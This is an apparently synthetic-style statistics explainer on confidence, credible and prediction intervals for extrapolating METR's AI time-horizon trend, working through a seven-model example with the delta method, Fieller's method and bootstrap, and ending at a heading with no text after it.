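# Bootstrap, Bayesian and model-averaged intervals for AI trend fits with few data points

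## Fitting a trend to a handful of AI models

Many forecasts of AI progress are extrapolations. An analyst plots a measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates, fits a line to the points and calculates when the line will reach a level of interest. There are often fewer than twenty points, which makes both the slope and the forecast date uncertain.

Statisticians can put an interval around such a line in several ways. The bootstrap refits the line to many data sets redrawn from the observed one. Bayesian regression combines the data with a stated prior opinion about the slope, and model averaging combines the forecasts of several curve shapes using explicit weights. All three build on an ordinary least-squares fit, and the textbook interval for that fit is the natural baseline.

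### From task results to a trend line

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long they take people. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI model works on them, and AI models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do.

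Measuring a time horizon takes two steps. First, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The original suite had 170 tasks, from one-second fragments of a programmer's work to projects of 30 hours. Then each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

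p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each AI model: β, which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend in a second, separate fit. They regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date by ordinary least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Logarithms are needed because the horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of 3,300. With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling, so the slope is the growth rate in doublings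 per year, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in years. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in the first step, when METR computes each model's time horizon. Nothing in that calculation forces the horizons to rise exponentially, so the straightness of the trend is an empirical finding. But each point on the chart is a rough statistical estimate. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that the error bars on a single horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

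The slope is more reliable than the individual points. If every task in the suite were twice as hard for AI models as its human time suggests, all the horizons would be too low by a similar factor, which on a logarithmic scale lowers the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested a version of this by propagating the uncertainty in the human completion times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

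Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more harmful because they change the slope of the fitted line. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. Consistently overestimating or underestimating how long these tasks take would bias the growth rate.

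### Why the points are few

The original trend line was fitted to 11 or 12 frontier AI models from 2019 to 2025 (the paper gives both counts), only seven of which date from 2024 or 2025. Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in the trend for those two years because it was based on so few models.

Data points are scarce partly because a trend in the state of the art uses only frontier AI models, meaning those that scored highest on the measure when they were released. Developers release many AI models each year, but few of them set a record. For example, Claude Opus 4 came out a month after o3, but METR measured its horizon at 101 minutes, compared with 121 for o3, so it doesn't count toward the frontier trend.

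The work of evaluating each model accounts for much of the rest. An evaluation takes about a thousand runs, followed by checks for cheating and broken tasks. This takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR skips some releases. It also loses some old data points. When it changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

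Long time horizons are also hard to measure, because a suite with few long tasks cannot separate AI models that complete nearly all of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

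*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's current figures in November, based on a newer and harder set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent AI models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time is about 110 days, a little over half the original 207. The human times behind it are less certain than before, because most of those in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal.

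The starting year affects the estimated doubling time as much as the choice of tasks does. In METR's January table, the doubling time is 196 days for data starting in 2019, 131 days for data starting in 2023 and 89 days for data starting in 2024. A later start may capture a real acceleration, but it leaves fewer data points to confirm it.

### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

Published forecasts attach several kinds of interval to lines like this, and the labels are easy to mix up.

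A 95% confidence interval for a fixed quantity, such as the growth rate, comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single computed interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, such as the measured horizon of the next frontier AI model. It includes the scatter of individual points as well as uncertainty about the line, so it is always wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date.

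A credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, which is the probability given to each possible value after taking the data into account. If one accepts the statistical model and the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the data), there is a 95% probability that the growth rate lies in a 95% credible interval.

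Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and it should match the interval's nominal level. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage is too narrow, whatever method produced it.

### The seven-model example

The example below uses only seven AI models from METR's series so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 release, and the dates are the models' public release dates. The subset omits other models that METR measured, including o1-preview, and keeps the January values even though METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. The fit is an illustration, not a METR result.

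| AI model | Release date | Time horizon (minutes) | Trend line (minutes) | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +1.20 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 | 5.4 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 | 15 | −1.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 67 | −0.15 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 87 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 159 | +0.43 |
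| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 284 | +0.17 |

Write x for the release date in years and y for the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 16.37 / 5.86 = 2.79 doublings per year

Dividing 365.25 days by 2.79 gives a doubling time of 131 days. The line passes through the average of the data, a horizon of 32 minutes in early October 2024.

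The last column of the table holds the residuals, the vertical distances from the points to the line. Their squares add up to 4.60. Two of the seven points' worth of information has gone into the line's slope and height, so the divisor is five and not seven, and the residual spread is

s = √(4.60 / 5) = 0.96 doublings

A typical point therefore lies about a factor of two above or below the line. The standard error of the slope, which measures how much b would vary between samples of this kind, is the residual spread divided by the square root of 5.86, or 0.40 doublings per year.

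Least squares gives each of the seven points equal weight, which is reasonable here because METR's 95% intervals for the individual horizons are all between 1.4 and 2.2 doublings wide on the logarithmic scale. In minutes, the widths differ much more, with intervals of 170 to 729 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.6 to 6.9 for GPT-4.

R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, is 0.91, but this is weaker support for a straight line than it appears. Two flat levels with no steady growth, about 4 minutes for the three AI models of 2023 and 2024 and about 150 minutes for the four of 2025, would have an R² of 0.93. A series that starts low and ends high tends to have a large R², and with seven points that is little evidence about the path in between.

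More than half of the total rise falls in a single gap, the nine months between GPT-4o at 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60. Part of that jump may come from how the horizon is measured. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a slight improvement in that range produces a large gain in measured horizon. By their estimates, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

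Single points also affect the fit strongly. GPT-4 is at the far left of the chart, where a point has the most leverage on the slope, and it lies well above the line. Fitting only the other six AI models gives a doubling time of 104 days.

### The interval, and why the multiplier matters

The textbook 95% confidence interval for the growth rate is the estimate plus or minus a multiplier times the standard error. For seven points, the right multiplier is 2.57, from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom (seven points minus the two fitted quantities), rather than the familiar 1.96 from the normal distribution.

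| Multiplier | Growth rate (doublings per year) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1.96 | 2.02 to 3.57 | 102 to 181 |
| t with five degrees of freedom, 2.57 | 1.77 to 3.81 | 96 to 206 |

The doubling times are the reciprocals of the growth rates, so an interval for the growth rate can be converted into one for the doubling time as long as all of it lies above zero. The conversion makes the interval asymmetric, so the t interval extends 35 days below the estimate of 131 days and 75 days above it. With only seven points, the interval is wide enough to include both METR's November figure of about 110 days and the 196 days of the series that begins in 2019.

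The multiplier is larger because the true scatter around the line is unknown. The value 1.96 would be correct if the true spread were 0.96 doublings, but that figure is estimated from seven residuals. In 95% of samples of this size, the estimated spread would fall between 0.41 and 1.60 times the true one. When the points happen to lie close to the line, the estimated spread is too small, which shrinks the standard error and makes the interval too short just when the fit looks best. The t distribution has thicker tails than the normal to account for this uncertainty. An analyst who uses 1.96 with five degrees of freedom gets an interval with 89% coverage, which misses the true growth rate about twice as often as a 95% interval should.

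The correction shrinks quickly as points are added. The multiplier is 12.7 for three points, 4.30 for four, 2.57 for seven, 2.23 for twelve (the size of METR's original series) and 2.10 for twenty. The correction hardly matters for a line through twenty AI models, but it widens the interval for the growth rate by almost a third when the line is fitted to the seven frontier AI models of 2024 and 2025.

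METR's own 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, narrower than the interval in either row of the table. METR uses more AI models than the example, and it computes its intervals by resampling tasks and attempts, which captures a different source of error from the scatter of the points around the line.

The t multiplier accounts only for the unknown size of the scatter. The interval of 96 to 206 days still depends on the true trend being straight on the logarithmic scale, and on the residuals being independent, equally spread along the line and roughly normal. In the example, the residuals come in blocks, with one positive, then three negative, then three positive. A curve that was flat until 2024 and steep afterwards would produce that pattern, but chance would also produce it fairly often.

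## From a growth rate to a date

The trend line predicts a time horizon from a release date, but most forecasts need the date on which the line reaches a given horizon. Statisticians call this inverse regression, or calibration, after the way laboratories calibrate measuring instruments. A technician records an instrument's readings for several known weights, fits a line through them, and then uses the line to estimate an unknown weight from its reading. Osborne (1991) reviewed the methods in *Statistical Calibration*. Forecasting a milestone date means extrapolating well beyond the last data point, whereas an unknown weight usually falls within the range of the known ones.

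The milestone is a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Kwa and colleagues chose that length partly because new employees start to produce economic value after about a month. They extend their 2019–2025 trend to estimate that AI will reach this milestone in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### The estimate

Write the trend line as y = a + bx, where a is the intercept and b is the growth rate, and let L be the milestone on the same logarithmic scale. For 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, L is 13.29. Setting the line equal to L and solving for the date gives

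x₀ = (L − a) / b = x̄ + (L − ȳ) / b

The second form is easier to follow. It starts at the centre of the data and adds the time to the milestone, which is the number of doublings still needed divided by the doublings per year. In the seven-model example, the centre is a horizon of 32 minutes in early October 2024. The 167-hour milestone is 8.31 doublings higher, which takes 2.97 years at 2.79 doublings per year, so the line reaches it in late September 2027.

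An analyst could avoid the division by fitting the line the other way round, with the date as the outcome and the horizon as the predictor. Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, call this reverse regression and report that many practitioners at NASA use it. The method assumes that the horizons are exact and the dates are noisy, but release dates are known and horizons are rough estimates. It also pulls every estimated date towards the centre of the data, multiplying its distance from the centre by R². In the example, that distance shrinks from 2.97 years to 2.70 and the forecast becomes earlier, June 2027, only because the horizons are noisy. Parker and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in large samples, reverse regression has a smaller average squared error than the usual fit only for dates close to the centre.

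### Why the slope matters most

If every horizon is too high by a factor of two, the forecast date is one doubling time too early, however distant the milestone is. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more for more distant milestones.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an AI model whose measured horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 218 days, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while a true horizon half the measured one would add only 0.6 years.

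The comparison somewhat understates how much the level matters relative to the doubling time, because the data rule out a doubling time twice as long much more firmly than a horizon half as long. The same paper's 95% interval for the doubling time is roughly plus or minus 19%. A doubling time 19% longer would still delay the milestone by 0.9 years, compared with 0.6 years from halving the horizon.

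METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If all seven horizons in the example fell by 20%, the line would take 42 days longer to reach 167 hours. If only the four from 2025 fell by 20%, the growth rate would also drop, and the line would reach 167 hours 91 days later, in late December 2027.

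### The delta method

The delta method treats the formula for the date as a straight line near the estimate and adds up the errors that go into it. Let d be the distance in years from the centre of the data to the estimated date, and let S be the sum of squared deviations of the release dates, which is 5.86 in the example. An error of one doubling in the average level ȳ moves the date by 1/b years. An error of one doubling per year in the slope moves it by d/b years. In a least-squares fit these two errors are independent, so their variances add:

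SE(x₀) = (s / b) · √(1/n + d²/S)

Here n is the number of AI models and s is the residual spread, 0.96 doublings. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the level, and the d²/S term from uncertainty about the slope. The slope term is zero at the centre of the data, where d is zero. In the example, it overtakes the level term 11 months from the centre and makes up 91% of the variance at the milestone. Uncertainty about the level alone would give the date a standard error of 47 days, and uncertainty about the slope alone would give 154 days. Together they give 161 days.

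The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.57 standard errors, or about 14 months each way. It runs from August 2026 to November 2028.

The main weakness of the delta-method interval is that it is symmetric, even though equal errors in the growth rate produce unequal errors in the date. At the fast end of the 95% interval for the growth rate, the 8.31 doublings take about 9 months less than the estimate, and at the slow end they take about 20 months more. The delta method puts the same margin on both sides of the estimate, so both of its limits are too early.

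For ordinary calibration this may not matter much. Parker and colleagues simulated calibrations with six points and a true slope only four standard errors above zero, and their delta intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But they tested values inside the range of the data, and the milestone in the seven-model example is well outside that range, 2.6 times as far from the centre of the data as the latest AI model.

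### Fieller's method

The statistician E. C. Fieller solved the problem exactly in a series of papers between 1932 and 1954. His method applies to any ratio of two normally distributed estimates, such as the strength of a drug relative to a standard one. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, points out that the date at which a line reaches a level is a ratio of this kind. Fieller's method avoids approximating the date and tests every possible date in turn:

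1. Choose a candidate date x and suppose that the true line reaches the milestone on that date. The fitted line should then differ from L at x only through sampling error.
2. Divide the difference by its standard error:

   T(x) = (L − a − bx) / (s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S))

If the supposition is right, T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the true date is.
3. Keep the date if T lies between −t and t, where t is the usual multiplier (2.57 for seven points).

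The remaining dates form the interval. On a chart, they are the dates at which a horizontal line at 167 hours lies inside the confidence band around the trend line. The band widens away from the data, so the horizontal gap between its edges grows, and the interval extends further to the right of the trend line than to the left.

Squaring the condition in the last step gives a quadratic inequality in x. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, give its solution, which can be rearranged as

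x̄ + [d ± (ts/b) · √(d²/S + (1 − g)/n)] / (1 − g), where g = t²s² / (b²S)

The quantity g measures how well the data determine the slope. It is the square of the ratio of the growth rate's margin of error to the growth rate. In the example the margin is 1.02 and the growth rate is 2.79, so g is 0.13. Setting g to zero gives the delta interval, so the two methods agree when the slope is precise.

With g at 0.13, Fieller's interval runs from November 2026 to June 2029, or from 10 months before the estimate to 21 months after it. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that the method has exactly its stated coverage for normally distributed data. For a trend line, exact coverage also depends on the assumptions behind the t interval for the growth rate.

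Both intervals use only data up to November 2025, and the earliest date in each has since passed. They give a range for when the trend line reaches 167 hours. Forecasting when a newly measured AI model will score 167 hours requires a prediction interval instead.

The two methods can disagree much more than this on real data. In *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables*, Kordas and Petrakos (2017) reanalysed five eighteenth-century measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, taken at places from Quito to Lapland. The fitted line's intercept divided by its slope estimates how close the Earth is to a perfect sphere. The estimate is 235, and the modern value is 297. The delta method gives a 95% interval of 73 to 398, and Fieller's method gives 139 to 755. Both intervals contain the modern value, but the delta interval includes many low values that are inconsistent with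 the data and leaves out high values that are consistent with them.

### Four AI models, and then three

Fieller's interval is finite only if g is less than one, which means that the confidence interval for the growth rate excludes zero. Franz describes this condition as necessary and sufficient. If the data are compatible with a growth rate near zero, they are also compatible with a milestone date arbitrarily far in the future.

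A trend fitted to a few recent AI models can come close to this limit even when the fit looks excellent. Fitting only the example's four AI models from 2025 gives a doubling time of 120 days and an R² of 0.93, with every point within 25% of the line's value. The line crosses 167 hours in late June 2027, but Fieller's 95% interval for that date runs from July 2026 to December 2036.

One reason is that the four release dates span only nine months, which reduces S from 5.86 to 0.33. This raises the standard error of the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.58 doublings per year, even though the points lie much closer to the line. The other reason is that the multiplier is 4.30 with only two degrees of freedom. The resulting interval for the growth rate is 0.53 to 5.54 doublings per year, or a doubling time of 66 to 688 days. An analyst who used 1.96 by mistake would get a date between December 2026 and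 September 2028, with no sign of the error.

The delta interval for the same four AI models runs from October 2025 to February 2029. It starts a month before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours.

Franz suggests a rule of thumb that the delta method is safe when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. The four-model fit passes easily, at 19%. But Franz's published simulations used samples of 20 and 500, where the multiplier is close to 2, so the rule doesn't apply to four points. The value of g, which is 0.68 for the four AI models, is a better guide because it includes the multiplier.

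If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also left out, the trend fitted to the remaining three AI models has an R² of 0.99 and a doubling time of 158 days. The estimated growth rate is 11.2 standard errors above zero, but with three points the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it includes zero.

| AI models in the fit | g | Line crosses 167 hours | Delta interval | Fieller's interval |
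|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.13 | September 2027 | August 2026 to November 2028 | November 2026 to June 2029 |
| Four from 2025 | 0.68 | June 2027 | October 2025 to February 2029 | July 2026 to December 2036 |
| Last three of 2025 | 1.28 | January 2028 | April 2025 to October 2030 | After September 2026, with no latest date |

### What an unbounded interval means

The last entry in the table gives only some of the dates that Fieller's method allows for the three AI models. The method also allows every date before about 2007. Those dates come from falling trend lines, which would have passed through 167 hours on their way down. A forecaster can dismiss them, since no AI system had such a horizon in 2007. With those dates excluded, the line reaches a one-month horizon no earlier than September 2026 at 95% confidence, and the data put no upper limit on the date.

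In a worse case, the method rules out no dates. According to Von Luxburg and Franz, this happens when neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio can be distinguished from zero. For a trend line, this means that a flat line at the milestone level would fit the data acceptably. That can't easily happen with a milestone eight doublings above the average AI model, but it can with one close to current scores.

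Any method that always produces two dates can fall short of its stated coverage by an arbitrarily large amount. Franz cites a 1987 theorem by Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang that proves this for any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio. The true growth rate might be so close to zero that the true date lies beyond any limit the method is likely to give. The only way to avoid this is to know in advance, from a source outside the data, that growth exceeds some minimum.

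If analysts publish a 95% interval only when it is finite, its coverage can fall below 95%. The 95% is an average over finite and unbounded intervals, and the unbounded ones contain the true date more often. Franz notes that coverage among the finite intervals alone can be arbitrarily low. An analyst who tries several starting years and reports the one that gives a finite range of dates is making this selection.

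### Turning simulated slopes into dates

Instead of using formulas, many forecasters generate thousands of plausible trend lines, either by bootstrap or by drawing from a Bayesian posterior, and calculate the date when each one crosses the threshold. Kwa and colleagues did this with 10,000 random perturbations of their data for each source of error, and plotted the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the dates.

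The method works well as long as all the simulated slopes are clearly positive. A slope just above zero gives a date centuries in the future and one just below zero gives a date centuries in the past, so two nearly identical trends end up at opposite ends of the list of dates.

In a Bayesian regression with a flat prior, the posterior for the growth rate is a t distribution centred on the least-squares estimate. About 4 in 10,000 draws have a growth rate of zero or less in the seven-model example, compared with about 174 in 10,000 for the four AI models of 2025. It is sensible to record these draws as "never" and rank them after all the finite dates, because the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles then match Fieller's limits almost exactly.

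Other treatments can change the interval a great deal. If the analyst of the four AI models deletes the 174 awkward draws as errors, the late limit moves from December 2036 to September 2030, even though they are fewer than 2% of the draws. Leaving them in the list as past dates also moves the late limit to September 2030, and it makes the early limit earlier.

Means are much less reliable than percentiles here. Franz explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, because denominators near zero produce results too large to average out. The same is true if the denominator follows a t distribution. Among 10,000 draws for the four AI models, about two will have a slope within 0.01 of zero. Each of these puts the crossing at least 600 years before or after the centre of the data and shifts the mean date by at least three weeks. A slope ten times closer to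 zero shifts it by at least seven months. Taking more draws doesn't fix this, because it also produces more extreme values.

The median and other percentiles depend only on the order of the draws, so it makes no difference whether the latest date is 2040 or 9000. With the flat prior and the "never" rule, the median is practically equal to the least-squares estimate, which is June 2027 for the four AI models. If more than 2.5% of the draws are "never", the 97.5th percentile is "never" too, which is the simulated counterpart of an unbounded Fieller interval. Doubling times are also reciprocals of the slope, so an analyst shouldn't average them either, but can safely average growth rates and convert the result.

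This concern disappears when the slope is precise enough. Parker and colleagues observe that a good laboratory instrument can have a slope a hundred standard errors from zero, so a draw near zero never occurs in practice. The slope is seven standard errors from zero in the seven-model example and five in the four-model fit.

Another remedy for the bootstrap, which Franz credits to Hwang, is to resample the statistic T from Fieller's method instead of the date. The analyst uses the resampled values in place of the t multiplier and solves the same quadratic, so the interval can be unbounded when the data are too weak to bound the date. In Franz's simulations with 20 pairs of measurements, this version performed as well as Fieller's method, while the ordinary bootstrap failed when the denominator was close to zero. With fewer than 15 pairs, intervals from both kinds of bootstrap contained the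 true value slightly less often than they should.

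## Why an interval for the line is not a forecast interval

Fieller's interval for the seven-model example, November 2026 to June 2029, is a range for the date when a straight line reaches 167 hours. A forecast of when AI will manage a month's work can go wrong in more ways than that. A published date range may include any of four uncertainties:

- The position of the line: a few noisy points leave its slope and height uncertain.
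- Scatter: AI models land above and below the line, so a new one can reach a level before or after the line does.
- Trend changes: growth may speed up, slow down or stop after the last data point.
- The measure: a time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks may not be what people mean by a month's work.

### Two bands around one line

The confidence band shows where the true line could be at each date x:

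a + bx ± t · s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

The prediction band shows where the measured horizon of a new AI model released on that date could be:

a + bx ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

The only difference is the 1 under the root, which represents the new AI model's own scatter about the line. More data shrink the other two terms towards zero but leave the 1 unchanged. With hundreds of AI models, an analyst would know the line almost exactly, but the 95% prediction band would still extend nearly two doublings on either side of it.

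At the centre of the example's data, in October 2024, the prediction band is almost three times as wide as the confidence band. By late September 2027, when the line reaches 167 hours, the prediction band is only 27% wider, because most of the uncertainty that far out comes from the slope. On that date the confidence band runs from about 19 to 1,500 hours, and the prediction band from about 10 to 2,700 hours.

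Adding the 1 to Fieller's test turns the prediction band into a range of dates. A reading of 167 hours falls inside the 95% band for AI models released between about August 2026 and October 2029. This range extends just under four months further at each end than the interval for the line alone.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, after the example's data end, so it provides a small test of the forecast. The line predicts 7 hours for that date, with a prediction band from 53 minutes to 55 hours. The estimate of about 12 hours that Cotra cites is well inside the band, but an estimate could easily fall inside a band whose top is 60 times its bottom.

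Neither band includes errors that all the points share, because these do not affect the scatter. For instance, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the example's date forward by seven to ten weeks.

Both date ranges also assume that the line continues. The data cover less than three years, and the prediction range ends almost four years after the last point.

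### The first AI model to cross

People who ask when AI will reach a one-month horizon usually mean when the first AI model will do so. That is a different event from the trend line crossing 167 hours, and it can happen earlier because only one of many releases has to land far enough above the line.

Suppose an analyst knows the example's line exactly, and one AI model comes out every month, with readings that scatter independently about the line with a spread of 0.96 doublings. The median date of the first reading above 167 hours is then nearly three months before the line reaches that level. If one model comes out every three months instead, the wait for the next release roughly cancels this lead, and the first reading above 167 hours is about as likely to come after the line reaches that level as before.

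The slower pace is closer to the example, in which four frontier AI models came out in nine months of 2025. A line fitted to frontier AI models also already includes part of the effect, because each point is the best of several releases. The correction would be larger for a line fitted to all 33 AI models in METR's original series, because only 17 of them were frontier AI models.

Some of the scatter is measurement error, so the first AI model to score above a level is more likely than most to have scored too high by chance. The example's line reaches 12 hours in mid-May 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours about three months earlier. But the 95% interval for that score starts at 5.3 hours, so the model's true horizon could have been below the line.

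### How METR words its range

Kwa and colleagues describe mid-2028 to mid-2030 as an 80% "confidence interval for the release date" of AI that can complete month-long software tasks. They calculated the range by perturbing past data and refitting the line, which gives a distribution for when the line reaches one month. This is different from the prediction interval a reader might expect for a future event such as a release date.

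The same sentence includes two conditions, that the trend continues and that performance carries over to real-world tasks. According to a note under the figure with the calculation, most of the authors' uncertainty comes from future trend changes and doubts about whether the results hold for real work (external validity). If "most" means more than half of the variance, and the sources of uncertainty are independent, a full 80% range would be at least 1.4 times as wide, or almost three years instead of two. The paper's introduction gives a different range, mid-2028 to mid-2031, without a percentage.

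Shorter versions tend to omit the conditions. The paper's abstract keeps only the one about real-world tasks. The summary of the accompanying post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, includes neither condition and gives no range. It says that extrapolating the trend "predicts" that in under five years AI agents will be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

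Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. They are using a line fitted to software tasks as a forecast about jobs. The shaded region around the line represents sampling error and doesn't show how far off such a forecast could be.

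Secondary reports can get even the growth rate wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the headline figure was seven. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both trends to a time horizon of one working month. The four-month trend reaches it at the end of 2027 and the seven-month trend at the end of 2029, so confusing them shifts the date by two years, as much as the whole width of METR's 80% interval.

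### Whether to model a change in the trend

Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix why they kept to a straight line. They had 12 frontier AI models and a two-parameter fit with an R² of at least 0.96, so they expected a curve with more parameters to fit the noise. The alternatives are also hard to distinguish from a straight line over the period with data. An accelerating curve is nearly straight while its curvature is small, and the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Because the data showed no sign of levelling off, they saw almost no way to predict when, or whether, a plateau would come. They accepted that a long-term forecast may need a very wide interval, but they treated quantifying trend changes as outside the paper's scope.

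They did discuss what might change the slope. They thought that training AI models to act as agents would probably raise the growth rate and that limits on computing power would lower it somewhat. They also thought AI would likely automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time left until horizons reached one month (167 hours). A 20-hour horizon is about three doublings short of that milestone, so they expected the acceleration to begin before the line reached it.

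The main argument for modelling such changes is that leaving them out gives them a probability of zero. If the data cannot show which curve is right, that is a reason to include several in the forecast. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a straight trend reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028, with a 95% interval that starts in March 2028, while an accelerating trend reaches it in November 2027. The straight trend's interval therefore excludes the accelerating trend's central estimate.

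AI trends have also changed slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but that benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (AI models trained to work through a problem before answering), too little for a sensitive test.

The seven-model example shows how much a change in growth rate could matter. Suppose the line is exactly right up to November 2025 and growth then switches to one of METR's other estimates. The horizon reaches 167 hours in February 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, and in August 2028 if it is 196 days. These dates are 18 months apart even though the example assumes no sampling error.

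Forecasters in other fields have long known that intervals which ignore such changes are too narrow. The general reason, given in *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), is that forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95% intervals from a common family of time-series methods contained only 71% to 87% of held-out values. The shortfall may be smaller for a regression line. According to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), standard time-series intervals usually include only random scatter, whereas regression intervals also allow for error in the estimated parameters. Neither kind allows for a change in the trend.

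### A narrow forecast and a wide one

In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

That range is 1.4 doublings wide. In the seven-model example, the 60% confidence interval for the line on the same date is 1.8 doublings wide and the 60% prediction interval is 2.5. Cotra used a longer series, which gives a more precise estimate of the slope, but her range still allowed for little change in the trend. She had moved the centre of her forecast to allow for faster growth without making the forecast much less certain.

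Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about a working week is closer to her January range than to that guess, but the tasks had changed, so the figure doesn't establish which forecast was better.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows for trend changes by including a parameter in its simulation for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. One of the time horizon paper's main authors pointed out in a note for METR that this parameter alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it. The width of such a forecast therefore comes largely from the forecasters' judgement.

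A wide range can still be in the wrong place. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given a probability below 4% to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. They then inferred a factor of 1.7 from a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. This is weak evidence that the forecast missed, because METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group nevertheless moved its forecast for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

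### Whether the measure stands for the milestone

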